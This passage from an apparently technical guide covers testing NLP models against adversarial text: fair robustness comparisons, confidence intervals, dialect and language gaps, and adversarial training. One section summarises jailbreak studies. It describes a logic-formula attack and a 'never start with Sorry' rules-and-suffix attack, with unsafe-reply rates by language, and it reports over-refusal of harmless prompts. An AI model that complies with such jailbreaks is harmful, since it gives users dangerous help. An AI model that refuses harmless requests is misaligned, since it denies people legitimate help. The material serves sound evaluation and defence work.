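| All 1,000 altered texts | 70% | 70% |
| The 300 texts that fooled A | 0% | 50% |
| The 300 texts that fooled B | 50% | 0% |

An attack on model A saves only the texts that A gets wrong, so A scores zero on them. Model B might get half of them right because it makes some different mistakes, and it would then look better even if it were no more robust. A model that resembles A, perhaps because it started from the same pretrained model, will share more of A's mistakes and score lower than B. AdvGLUE, for example, has this bias against BERT and RoBERTa.

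If a tester needs a fixed test set, the fairest option is to build it without using any of the models being compared. Another option is to attack every model, test each one on the sets built against the others, and publish all the scores. In the example, A's score on B's set and B's score on A's set are both 50%, which correctly suggests a tie.

TCAB would be a poor fixed test set for ranking models. Every text in it fooled BERT, RoBERTa or XLNet, and the original label no longer fits many of them. Mechanical Turk workers labelled 5,581 of the texts, with five workers per text. Their label matched the original for about 81% of the abusive comments but only 48% to 52% of the sentiment texts, depending on the dataset. A model that gives the original label is therefore probably wrong on roughly half of the sentiment texts.

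### TextFlint's tests of 95 models

TextFlint's transformations never query the target model, so the altered texts don't bias comparisons towards one model as saved attacks do. Gui and colleagues used them to test 95 models and systems, all from 2021 or earlier, in more than 67,000 evaluations. They altered 24 standard datasets covering 12 tasks, and almost every model did significantly worse on the altered versions.

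One task was to judge a restaurant review's opinion of a single aspect, such as the food, while ignoring its opinion of others, such as the service. TextFlint altered 847 test examples by reversing the opinion of the aspect being judged, which changes the correct answer, or by adding contrary opinions about other aspects, which leaves the answer the same.

| Model | Original reviews | Opinion reversed | Contrary opinions added |
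|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | 19.3% | 44.6% |
| TD-LSTM | 86.4% | 22.4% | 81.4% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 37.2% | 56.0% |
| BERT+aspect | 90.3% | 62.6% | 81.6% |
| LCF-BERT | 90.3% | 53.5% | 86.8% |

The three versions of BERT are practically tied on the original reviews but differ by up to 31 points on altered ones. BERT+aspect does best when the opinion changes, and LCF-BERT does best when the review contains distractions. Gui and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes models generalise better, which holds for some of these comparisons. But on reviews with added opinions, plain BERT scored 25 points lower than TD-LSTM, which has no such pretraining. Their claim that most of the models are almost unusable in real situations goes too far, because every text in these test sets contains the difficult change and most real customer reviews would not.

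They also tested commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google on named entity recognition. They measured F1, which combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct. When TextFlint replaced names with longer ones, Microsoft's score fell from 82.7 to 52.5, Amazon's from 69.7 to 57.6 and Google's from 59.1 to 53.4, which moved Microsoft from first place to last. Google's low starting score is partly an artefact of the test. They read 100 errors and found that Google often marked a name inside a longer name, which the dataset's labels don't allow for, so the fall in a system's own score is more informative here than the ranking.

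The paper also shows why researchers should publish predictions as well as summary tables. Two of its tables give the same ten scores for models that had to recognise unfamiliar names, but assign seven of them to different models. The model TENER loses 36 points in one table and 20 in the other. Gui and colleagues use the smaller figure to argue that unfamiliar names and spelling errors together lower TENER's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. With the larger figure, the separate losses add up to 46.7 points, more than the combined loss of 45.6, so the argument fails.

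### Commercial and academic entity linking

Goel and colleagues used Robustness Gym to compare systems for entity linking, which matches each name in a text to the right Wikipedia page. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", for example, the first "Lincoln" refers to the car maker and the second to the city in Nebraska. They compared services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon with three academic systems (Bootleg, REL and WAT) and a baseline that always picks the most popular page with a matching name.

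On one test set of 100,000 names from Wikipedia sentences, Bootleg found the right page most often, 12 points ahead of Microsoft, which was more than 16 points ahead of the other two commercial services. All the systems did worse on rare entities. On the most popular entities, Google beat Microsoft by more than 11 points, so the better commercial choice depends on what users write about.

On AIDA, a second dataset, the popularity baseline beat all three commercial services by at least 1.7 points. Its errors resembled theirs, so Goel and colleagues suspected that the services often return the best-known answer instead of using the context. Microsoft's score fell from 66.0 on sentences where all the names were capitalized to 35.7 where none were, and Google's fell from 54.1 to 38.2.

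The comparison has weaknesses as a ranking. Goel and colleagues took the Wikipedia subsets from the paper that introduced Bootleg, and they acknowledge that this may partly explain why Bootleg was so consistent. Amazon's service only found names and didn't link them. The researchers added a simple text-matching step, so Amazon's score reflects both the service and that step. The commercial results date from about 2021, and the companies may have changed the services since.

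### Sampling error

Even when the set-up is identical, a success rate from a sample of texts is only an estimate. If an attack succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For the difference between two rates measured on separate samples, it is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

For the success rates of 80% and 70% at the start of this section, with 100 attempts on each model, the part under the second square root is 0.0016 + 0.0021 = 0.0037. Its square root is about 0.061, which multiplied by 1.96 gives a margin of 11.9 points.

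| | 100 attempts per model | 1,000 attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| First model, 80% | 72.2% to 87.8% | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| Second model, 70% | 61.0% to 79.0% | 67.2% to 72.8% |
| Difference, 10 points | −1.9 to 21.9 points | 6.2 to 13.8 points |

With 100 attempts, the interval includes zero, so the models may be equally vulnerable, but with 1,000 it excludes zero. Smaller gaps need far more attempts, about 3,200 per model to distinguish 80% from 78%.

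Attacking the same texts on both models can give a clearer answer from fewer attempts. Suppose that both models classify the same 100 texts correctly, and that the attack flips 65 on both, 15 on the first model only and 5 on the second only. The success rates are again 80% and 70%, but the texts on which the models agree no longer add noise. If b and c are the numbers flipped on only one model, the margin is

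1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 8.5 points here. The interval runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points and excludes zero.

The number n counts attempted attacks, so it excludes texts that the attack skipped. Running ten attacks on 100 texts doesn't produce 1,000 independent results, because a text that is easy for one attack is often easy for another. The formula for a single rate is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. It would give TextFooler's 100% success on IMDB a margin of zero, although that result came from at most 100 reviews. A common rule of thumb, 3/n, allows for a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

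A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which texts were sampled. It can't correct for a biased sample, such as one that contains only positive reviews, or for altered texts that are invalid. It also doesn't cover variation from training, where two copies of a model can differ because they started from different random seeds. Morris and colleagues averaged the results of their training experiments over five seeds.

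### A reporting checklist

In 2021, Goel and colleagues complained that evaluation tools let users save their progress but gave them little help with numbering versions or sharing results. Another team can repeat a comparison of classifiers if the report includes the following details. For a comparison of chat models, the report also needs to include details of the judge.

- *Test texts:* the dataset, the part of it used, the sampling method and an identifier for each text.
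- *Target model:* the exact saved model, its training data and embeddings, and the number of training runs. For a commercial service, give the dates of the test and describe any steps added to its output.
- *Attack:* the recipe and every component and threshold. TextAttack can print these in full, and the printout is safer than the recipe's name.
- *Query budget:* the cap, the average number of queries used, and whether texts that reached the cap count as failures.
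- *Software:* the toolkit, its version number and the versions of the packages it depends on.
- *Type of comparison:* fresh attacks or a fixed set and, for a fixed set, which models the attack used to select the texts.
- *Counts:* the number of texts tested, classified correctly, attacked and flipped, so that readers can calculate any of the usual rates.
- *Uncertainty:* a confidence interval for the difference between the models, and the spread across training runs if there was more than one.
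- *Validity:* the number of altered texts that people checked, the question they answered and the share they accepted.
- *Saved output:* every original text with its altered version and each model's predictions.

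## Comparing vulnerability across social groups, dialects and languages

A model can do well overall on a test set and still fail more often on text by or about some groups of its users. To check for this, a tester runs the same attack on the same model and compares the results across groups of texts. The tester can calculate the three standard measures separately for each group, but which group is worse off can depend on the measure.

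Suppose a classifier gets 90% of group A's texts right, and an attack flips half of those predictions. The classifier gets 70% of group B's texts right, and the attack flips 40% of those.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy under attack | 45% | 42% |

Group B looks less vulnerable by attack success rate, probably because the attack could only flip texts the model had classified correctly, and for group B those were the easier ones. But the model gives group B's members fewer correct answers both before and after the attack. Most people never send an altered text, so for them the 20-point gap in clean accuracy is the main harm. Accuracy under attack matters more for systems such as spam filters, which attackers probe every day.

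### Splitting a test set by group

The easiest way to compare groups is to divide existing test data into subpopulations. This works if the data record who wrote each text or if the texts mention a group, but the two splits test different things. For example, a search for "she" and "her" finds texts about women, whoever wrote them.

Goel and colleagues used word searches of this kind in their three-hour trial with Salesforce's sentiment team, whose main concern was bias against identity groups. They first selected texts containing any of nine identity-related words and found that the model did no worse on them than on average. They then selected texts by topic words, and performance fell by up to 18% on some topics. This drop reflects differences between topics and does not measure social bias. Of the 172 slices they tested, 12 showed a significant drop. Some of these may be flukes, since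 chance alone would make about nine of 172 slices look weak.

The result for the nine words is reassuring but narrow. People rarely name their own religion or ethnicity when they complain about a product, so a model could do badly on messages written by members of a group and still pass this test.

TextFlint has a ready-made gender subpopulation, and Gui and colleagues list gender bias and location bias as a separate part of its analysis. A gap in results between texts about women and texts about men could come from differences in topic or length.

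### Swapping identity terms

A tester can rule out such differences by changing only the identity term in a sentence, as CheckList's invariance tests allow. For example, the tester can fill the blank in "My new neighbour is a ___ woman" with different religions or nationalities, and a sentiment classifier should give every version the same label. The tester has to leave out sentences where the swap changes the correct answer, which depends on the task. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in "Muslim families celebrated Eid" does not change the sentiment, but it could make the sentence false and so change the correct answer for a fact-checking model.

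For a filter that labels text safe or unsafe, *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) uses the demographic parity gap, which needs only black-box access:

gap = |P(unsafe label | group A) − P(unsafe label | group B)|.

If a filter flags 12% of sentences that mention one religion and 5% of the same sentences with another religion substituted, the identity term must be causing the difference. A difference is harder to interpret in naturally occurring text, where one group's messages may contain more abuse than the other's. Error rates can also differ between groups even when flagging rates are equal.

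Testers of chat models often state a user's identity in the prompt. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) describes adding a phrase like "As a woman" to a request for help with something illegal, then comparing the share of safe replies across genders, ages, races, religions and occupations.

Stating an identity and writing like a member of the group may have different effects on a model. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that naming an identity made chat models refuse more often, while wording the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, brought refusals close to zero. Only the instruction was in dialect, with the rest of the prompt in standard English. A team that tested only stated identities would have concluded that these users are refused too often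 and missed that people who write in dialect may be getting too little protection.

Group differences can also be real but small compared with the effects of other factors. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) analysed 125,715 exchanges between chat models and simulated users in crisis. The odds that a reply improved the situation were 23.5% lower for elderly users. If 50% of replies improved the situation for the comparison group, about 43% would do so for elderly users. Demographics accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the model, the type of harm and the stage of the crisis accounted for 96.1%. These are probably shares of the variation the analysis could explain, not of all the variation between replies, because they add up to almost 100%.

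### Altering word endings with Morpheus

More than 700 million people, about two-thirds of all English speakers, speak English as a second language. Many of them, like speakers of some dialects, vary word endings in ways that standard English doesn't. *It's Morphin' Time!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Morpheus attack to test whether models can handle this variation.

For each noun, verb and adjective in a sentence, Morpheus tries the other inflected forms, usually fewer than five, and keeps the one that increases the model's error most. It stops once the model's score reaches zero. If that hasn't happened by the end of the sentence, it tries again from the other end. In one example, it changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and BERT's answer changed from "2018" to "no answer".

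The table shows average scores before and after the attack, along with a baseline that uses randomly chosen endings. Question answering scores are F1 on answerable questions, and translation scores are BLEU for English to French.

| Task and model | Original text | Random endings | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, BERT trained on answerable questions | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| Question answering, BERT trained on unanswerable ones too | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
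| Translation, Transformer-big | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Translation, ConvS2S | 40.8 | 27.7 | 17.3 |

The random baseline probably reflects everyday use better, because people don't normally choose word endings to confuse a model. In translation, random endings alone caused more than half of the total drop. In one case, after two endings were changed in a sentence about an air strike in Syria, Transformer-big produced a French sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

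Of the two versions of BERT, the one that had learned to recognise unanswerable questions lost more under attack (24 points, compared with 10) because it tended to respond "no answer" to unfamiliar grammar. A useful ability can therefore put people who use such grammar at a disadvantage.

Native US speakers judged that 14% of the altered questions were something no human would write. They attributed most of the rest to second-language speakers or beginners and only 12% to native speakers, so Morpheus's output seems closer to learners' English than to any native dialect. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus finds the word endings that confuse the target model, which may not be the errors learners make.

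### Rewriting text in a dialect

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) instead uses rules that never query the target model. The tool covers 50 English dialects and 189 grammatical features from a database that linguists compiled. It applies a dialect's obligatory features wherever the sentence allows, rare features 30% of the time, and those in between 60% of the time. For example, it can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying", a form found in African American English.

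BERT's F1 on a conversational question answering task fell from 77.2 in standard American English to 61.5 in Singapore English, 70.8 in Indian English and 71.2 in African American English. The score hardly changed in Chicano English (76.6), which differs less from the standard. When native speakers corrected or removed faulty rule-based changes in the Indian English questions, BERT's score rose to 72.3, so the rules had slightly overstated the drop.

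In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for AAVE. Rule-based changes lowered chat models' scores less than rewrites by AAVE speakers did. They hired the speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning, then had other people check that no essential information had changed. The two studies may differ because of how the speakers worked. In the Indian English test, speakers only corrected what the rules had produced, whereas the AAVE speakers rewrote whole problems and could also use conversational habits that no grammar rule covers.

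The average share of problems solved fell from 59.7% to 52.9% across the chat models that Lin and colleagues tested in late 2024. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, largely because its score on planning problems dropped from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, its planning score fell less, from 76.2% to 66.2%. GPT-o1, which reasons before it answers, lost 2.6 points overall. Later tests include Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, but *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that most evaluations still use artificial text or text without its context. The study instead used 100 excerpts from recorded conversations, and found that a model's ability to detect the dialect's features did not simply carry over to using them.

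### A real disagreement between measures

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six dialects. For each dialect, they counted only the questions that Multi-VALUE's rules had changed. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The last column gives the share of questions answered correctly in standard English that the model got wrong in dialect.

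| Variety | Questions | Accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 11,672 | 71.5% | – |
| Chicano English | 6,772 | 65.4% | 4.8% |
| Appalachian English | 9,776 | 68.7% | 6.2% |
| Southern English | 11,193 | 69.8% | 7.6% |
| African American English | 11,182 | 69.2% | 7.7% |
| Indian English | 11,554 | 68.8% | 9.2% |
| Singaporean English | 11,612 | 68.7% | 11.2% |

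Chicano English has the lowest accuracy of the dialects, even though the model lost the smallest share of its correct answers on it. The rules changed far fewer questions for this dialect, and those questions seem to have been harder even in standard English. The model kept 95.2% of its correct answers on the dialect versions but scored only 65.4%, so it answered at most 68.7% of the same questions correctly in standard English. At least 2.8 points of the 6.1-point gap therefore come from which questions were in the set rather than from dialect.

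Another weakness of the last column is that it counts only the correct answers a model loses. The Singaporean set is almost the same as the standard one, so losing 11.2% of the correct answers should have lowered accuracy by about eight points. Accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, so the model must have gained about five points on questions it had got wrong before. Some answers probably flip in both directions whenever the wording changes. Testing a paraphrase in standard English would show how much of the loss is due to dialect. Attack success rates also leave out gains, because attacks skip texts that the model already gets wrong.

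Pan and colleagues also applied the grammar rules one at a time. Three of them had large effects: using "it" instead of "there" (as in "It's some food in the fridge"), leaving out "is" or "are", and using "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied, it alone accounted for at least 45% of the drop.

Training on questions altered by a few such rules might therefore help speakers of several dialects at once, as Pan and colleagues suggest, but a fix for one group can have side effects. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites research, not specific to text, in which adversarial training widened accuracy gaps between classes and attempts to reduce bias made the groups they were meant to help easier to attack. A team that retrains a model should repeat the comparison for every group, including those that did well before.

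### Attack success in different languages

For chat models, an attack can reverse the ranking of languages by vulnerability. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, sent 200 harmful requests to six models in ten languages, first plainly and then using two attacks. One attack rewrote the request as a logical formula and presented it as an exercise in formal semantics. The other added rules, such as never starting a reply with "Sorry", and a string of text meant to make the model comply. The table shows the share of unsafe replies for some of the combinations.

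| Model | Language | Plain request | Logic attack | Rules and added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | English | 2.0% | 59.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Telugu | 35.5% | 27.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | English | 4.0% | 61.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | Bengali | 8.0% | 63.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | English | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Swahili | 6.0% | 29.5% | 47.5% |

Across the six models, English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe under the logic attack. Telugu was the third least safe for plain requests but the safest under both attacks. Atil and colleagues suggest that models process unusual prompts better in languages they handle well. That may be right, but their measure also makes languages that a model handles poorly look safer, because it counts only unsafe replies. A garbled or irrelevant reply therefore lowers the unsafe rate as much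 as a proper refusal.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Low measured harm often meant that a model had not understood the request. The paper recommends reporting how often the model understood, and warns that automated judges can't yet replace native speakers in these languages. Poor translation can also hide weaknesses. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that human testers got more harmful replies than automated methods did in four African languages, and concluded that poor translation had made the attacks less effective.

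Refusal rates need the same caution. In one condition of *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Gemma-3-27B refused 93.0% of harmful prompts in Kannada, a language of southern India, and 71.9% in English, while Qwen3-32B refused 63.8% in Kannada and 80.9% in English. No single ranking of languages fits both models, and models can also differ widely within one language. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), two models' safety scores in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 points. A high refusal rate like Gemma's may not benefit Kannada speakers if the model also refuses their harmless questions. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that a Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

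### What was missing for Tibetan

Testers who work in a language that TextAttack and OpenAttack don't cover have to supply the missing parts themselves. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, show how much this can involve. To build a benchmark for Tibetan, they needed:

- *Target models.* They trained Tibetan classifiers on 9,276 news titles and 10,000 sentiment examples. The sentiment examples were translations from Chinese, so they may not represent what Tibetan speakers write.
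- *Substitutes.* They developed three attacks, which took replacement syllables or words from syllable embeddings, Tibetan language models and a database of similar-looking syllables that they had built themselves.
- *Human checks.* They discarded texts whose edit distance exceeded 10% of their length. Three people then rated each remaining text from 1 to 5, and it stayed in only if all three gave it a 4 or 5.

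Three sizes of CINO, a model for minority languages in China, scored between 55.7% and 57.3% on the finished benchmark. Those scores need to be compared with each model's clean accuracy on the same tasks. The rating scale also allowed a text to pass because it looked almost identical to the original, even though changing one letter can change a word's meaning. Asking the raters for the correct label would have been a stronger check.

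### Confounders

A test can create an apparent gap in vulnerability between two groups or hide a real one. Five causes of these errors are worth checking for before publishing a comparison.

- *Text length.* A longer text gives the attack more words to replace, so a group that writes longer messages may look more vulnerable. Comparing texts of similar length removes most of this effect.
- *Word-splitting.* A tokenizer breaks text into the pieces that a model reads, and it may break unfamiliar spellings or languages into many small ones. Users really do suffer from this, so the tester should report it as a possible cause and not correct for it.
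- *Synonym coverage.* WordNet and similar resources contain few dialect words. If an attack finds eight substitutes for each of group A's words and two for each of group B's, it will probably fail more often on B even if the model is equally weak on both. The average number of candidates per word shows whether this has happened.
- *Label noise.* Annotators who don't know a dialect may misread it. If 10% of group B's labels are wrong, even a perfect model scores only 90% on its texts. Members of the group should check a sample.
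- *Small samples.* Suppose that the opening example used 1,000 texts from group A and 100 from group B. The attack would then have only 70 correct predictions to work on in B, and the 10-point difference in success rate would have a margin of about 12 points either way. The three-point difference in accuracy under attack would have a margin of about 10. Only the gap in clean accuracy would be clearly larger than chance.

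## Turning attacks into training data

A developer who knows a model's weak points can add altered texts to its training data, in the hope that the model learns to handle them. The toolkits offer two ways to do this. Data augmentation alters texts by a fixed rule, without querying the model. Adversarial training attacks the model during training and adds texts that fool its current version. An augmented dataset takes one run to produce and works for any model. Adversarial examples take much longer to find and go out of date as the model changes, but they target mistakes the model actually makes.

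### Data augmentation

TextAttack's augmenters reuse the transformations and constraints of its attacks but leave out the search. The simplest ones swap words for synonyms from WordNet or for neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which Wei and Zou published in 2019, combines four random edits: replacing words with synonyms, inserting synonyms, swapping two words and deleting words. Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back, and often returns the original. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024), Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky found that 98% to 99% of back-translated texts were valid but around 80% were duplicates.

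If a user changes 10% of the words and makes four copies per example, 1,000 reviews of 20 words each become 5,000 reviews, and each copy differs from its original by about two words. Changing a higher share of words adds variety but is more likely to change the meaning. The 2020 TextAttack paper gives the share as 4 (for 4%) in one command and as .1 in another, so users may want to test the setting on a small file first.

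Augmentation helps most when there is little data. Morris and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on film reviews, with five runs for each size of training set. EDA and embedding swaps raised its accuracy most when the training set had very few reviews. A set of 100 reviews may not contain the word "superb", and an augmenter that swaps it in for "excellent" adds a labelled example with little effort. Such a swap adds less to a larger dataset, which probably contains the word already.

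Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets of 8,500 to 550,000 texts. They tried adding texts from back-translation and from SSMBA, which corrupts a text and has a language model restore it. This changed clean accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.3 percentage points compared with training on the original texts alone.

An augmenter copies the original label to every altered text, even when the alteration changes the correct label. EDA can delete the "not" from "not worth seeing" and still label the result negative. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) tags some of its transformations "possible-meaning-alteration", including one that replaces sums of money. Changing a price rarely affects the topic of a news story, but it can make a true claim false, so whether the transformation is safe depends on the task.

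### TextAttack's training loop

The 2020 release of TextAttack runs adversarial training with the command `textattack train --attack`, followed by the name of an attack recipe. The loop has four steps:

1. Train the model on the original texts for a set number of epochs, which are full passes through the training data.
2. Attack the current model with every training text.
3. Replace the original texts with the altered ones and keep the labels.
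4. Train on the altered texts, and return to step 2 at regular intervals.

Training starts with clean epochs because an untrained model gets many texts wrong, leaving the attack few correct predictions to flip. Repeating the attack matters because a model can memorise a fixed set of altered texts without learning to handle new ones.

Morris and colleagues tested the loop on an LSTM with 3,000 reviews from SST-2. The model became more robust to the attack used in training, but its accuracy on clean text fell.

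| Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original texts only | 77.3% |
| DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | 76.4% |
| DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.2% |
| TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.9% |

Both recipes replaced the original texts, so replacement alone can't explain why the model lost 15 points in 20 epochs with TextFooler and only one point with DeepWordBug. Wrong labels are a likely cause. DeepWordBug misspells words, and a misspelt review usually keeps its sentiment. TextFooler can turn "hardly memorable" into "just memorable", and the loop then teaches the model that "just memorable" is negative. The further loss between 20 and 75 epochs may be partly overfitting, because the model trained on original texts stopped early and the others ran for a fixed number of epochs.

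### A2T, a faster method

Yoo and Qi developed Attacking to Training (A2T) because most attacks were too slow to repeat throughout training. A2T keeps the original texts and adds adversarial ones. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, which is high when a model with parameters θ gives the correct label y of text x a low probability, and let A(θ, x, y) be the adversarial example that the attack finds. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average over the training data of

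L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y).

The weight α sets how much the adversarial examples count. Yoo and Qi used α = 1, which counts both losses equally, and did not tune it.

In practice, they attacked only part of the data. They trained for one epoch on the original texts, then ran three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, the program shuffles the training set and attacks one text after another, skipping those on which the attack fails, until the number of adversarial examples equals 20% of the set. It then trains on these examples together with all the original texts. For the 8,500 short film reviews, that means up to 1,700 adversarial examples and 10,200 texts in total. If every text counts equally, adversarial examples contribute only a sixth of the training signal, although the formula suggests half.

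Generating the examples once per epoch also saves memory. Many attacks need a sentence encoder or a second language model, which may not fit on the same GPU as the model being trained.

The attack resembles TextFooler but ranks words by gradients instead of deleting them one at a time. The importance of word xᵢ is

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇L(θ, x, y)‖₁,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the word's embedding eᵢ, and the double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of its components. A large value means that a small shift in the embedding would change the loss a lot. One pass forwards and one backwards through the model give the importance of every word, whereas deletion needs a separate query for each. A2T also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder with a smaller similarity model based on DistilBERT, which uses about a tenth of the memory, and looks up every word's neighbours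 in advance.

The table gives the time each attack took on 1,000 IMDB reviews with BERT as the target model.

| Attack | Seconds | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| A2T | 5,988 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Gradient ranking accounts for about three quarters of the time saved. But the loop needs a certain number of successful attacks, and A2T succeeds less often because its constraints are stricter. In the same paper, it flipped 42.9% of BERT's predictions on IMDB, compared with 85.0% for TextFooler. A2T is nearly three times as fast per review attacked, but if those rates apply to the timed runs, it is only about one and a half times as fast per adversarial example (about 14 seconds, compared with about 20 for TextFooler). However, fewer of TextFooler's examples are likely to be valid.

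Another way to save time, used for larger language models, is to keep a pool of earlier adversarial examples and refresh it during training, so that the attack doesn't have to start from scratch at every step. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) credits this method to work from 2024.

### Synonyms and masked-word suggestions

Yoo and Qi also tested a variant, A2T-MLM, that takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions for a masked word. The table shows how both versions affect BERT's clean accuracy.

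| Training | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 93.97% | 85.40% | 96.34% | 90.29% |
| A2T | 94.49% | 85.61% | 96.68% | 90.16% |
| A2T-MLM | 93.05% | 83.80% | 95.85% | 87.87% |

RoBERTa's results follow the same pattern. A2T raised clean accuracy on the three review datasets and lowered it slightly on SNLI, while A2T-MLM lowered it on all four. The gains from A2T are small. The 0.21-point gain on the short film reviews is about two of the 1,000 test reviews, which could easily be chance.

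The losses from A2T-MLM are more informative, especially on SNLI, where BERT lost 2.4 points and RoBERTa 3.0. If the attack changes "man" to "woman" in the premise "A man is playing a guitar", the sentence is still fluent but no longer entails the hypothesis "A man is playing an instrument". The altered pair keeps the label "entailment", so the model learns a false rule. The same swap in a film review would rarely change the correct label.

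The A2T-MLM variant also did worse on texts from other sources. Yoo and Qi report that it reduced accuracy on such texts in seven of eight cases, while A2T improved it in six. One exception for A2T was BERT trained on the short film reviews, which scored 90.6% on Yelp reviews without adversarial training, 88.5% with A2T and 85.3% with A2T-MLM.

### Choosing the settings

Mixing original and altered texts reduces the share of wrong labels in the training data. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of the training texts, and 60% of the altered texts no longer fit their original label. If the altered texts replace the originals, 48% of the labels are wrong. If the developer keeps all the originals and adds adversarial examples equal to 20% of them, 10% of the labels are wrong.

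Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, control the mixture with a single parameter, which they also call α:

α × loss on altered texts + (1 − α) × loss on original texts.

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 corresponds to TextAttack's replacement. A value of 0.5 weights the two losses equally, as A2T's formula does. Liu and colleagues trained a detector for malicious instructions hidden in texts that AI agents read. Changing α let them balance security against the agent's performance on its normal tasks, and the trade-off differed considerably between applications. A developer can try several values and choose one based on how the model handles real, unaltered texts as well as attacks.

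The choice of recipe depends on the model's task and the inputs it will receive. For a spam filter whose difficult inputs are mostly misspelled, DeepWordBug is a more sensible source of training texts than TextFooler. For natural language inference, where changing one word can reverse the correct answer, word substitutions suggested by a masked language model are a poor choice without further checks.

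Stricter constraints produce fewer wrong labels but also fewer training examples. TFAdjusted flipped 10.6% of BERT's predictions on short film reviews, so attacking all 8,500 training reviews might yield about 900 examples. Even A2T may produce fewer than its target of 1,700 examples. Its success rate against BERT on these reviews was 20.9% before adversarial training and 13.2% afterwards. At the first rate, it would need to attack about 8,100 reviews to reach the target, and at the second, attacking the whole training set would yield only about 1,100 examples. These rates come from test reviews, and the attack may succeed even less often on reviews the model has trained on. Developers should therefore record how many adversarial examples each epoch contained.

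Adding more adversarial examples doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. Yoo and Qi varied the number of adversarial examples from zero to 100% of the size of the IMDB training set and found that 20% gave a more robust BERT than larger shares did, though the differences were modest. The number of epochs also needs a limit, and the simplest rule is to stop when accuracy on unaltered validation texts starts to fall.

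### Finding mistakes

A drop in clean accuracy is the clearest sign that augmentation has gone wrong, but the developer has to measure it on texts that weren't used in the augmentation. *PSK at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), which describes a classifier for polarised social media posts in 22 languages, set aside 20% of the original data before adding any synthetic texts. If a developer splits the data after augmenting it, a validation text may be a near-copy of a training text, which makes the accuracy look too high.

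If a model retrained on the original texts alone, for the same number of epochs, keeps its accuracy, the altered texts probably caused the fall. Looking at where the new mistakes occur can help explain why. A sentiment model that gets worse mainly on reviews with "not" or "hardly" has probably trained on altered texts in which the attack removed or weakened a negation. The human check described earlier can confirm this, and running it before training can avoid the need to retrain.

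Adversarial training doesn't have to reduce performance on clean text, although *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) still lists this as a drawback, along with heavy computing demands. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) mostly avoided the reduction. They tested five training methods on three models: a retriever, which finds relevant passages, a reranker, which puts them in order, and a reward model, which scores chat replies. Average performance on ordinary tasks rose in eight of the 15 combinations, stayed the same in three and fell in four, by at most 0.6 points. The researchers had chosen the training strength that gave the lowest loss on unaltered development data, which favours good results on clean text.

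### Training without altered texts

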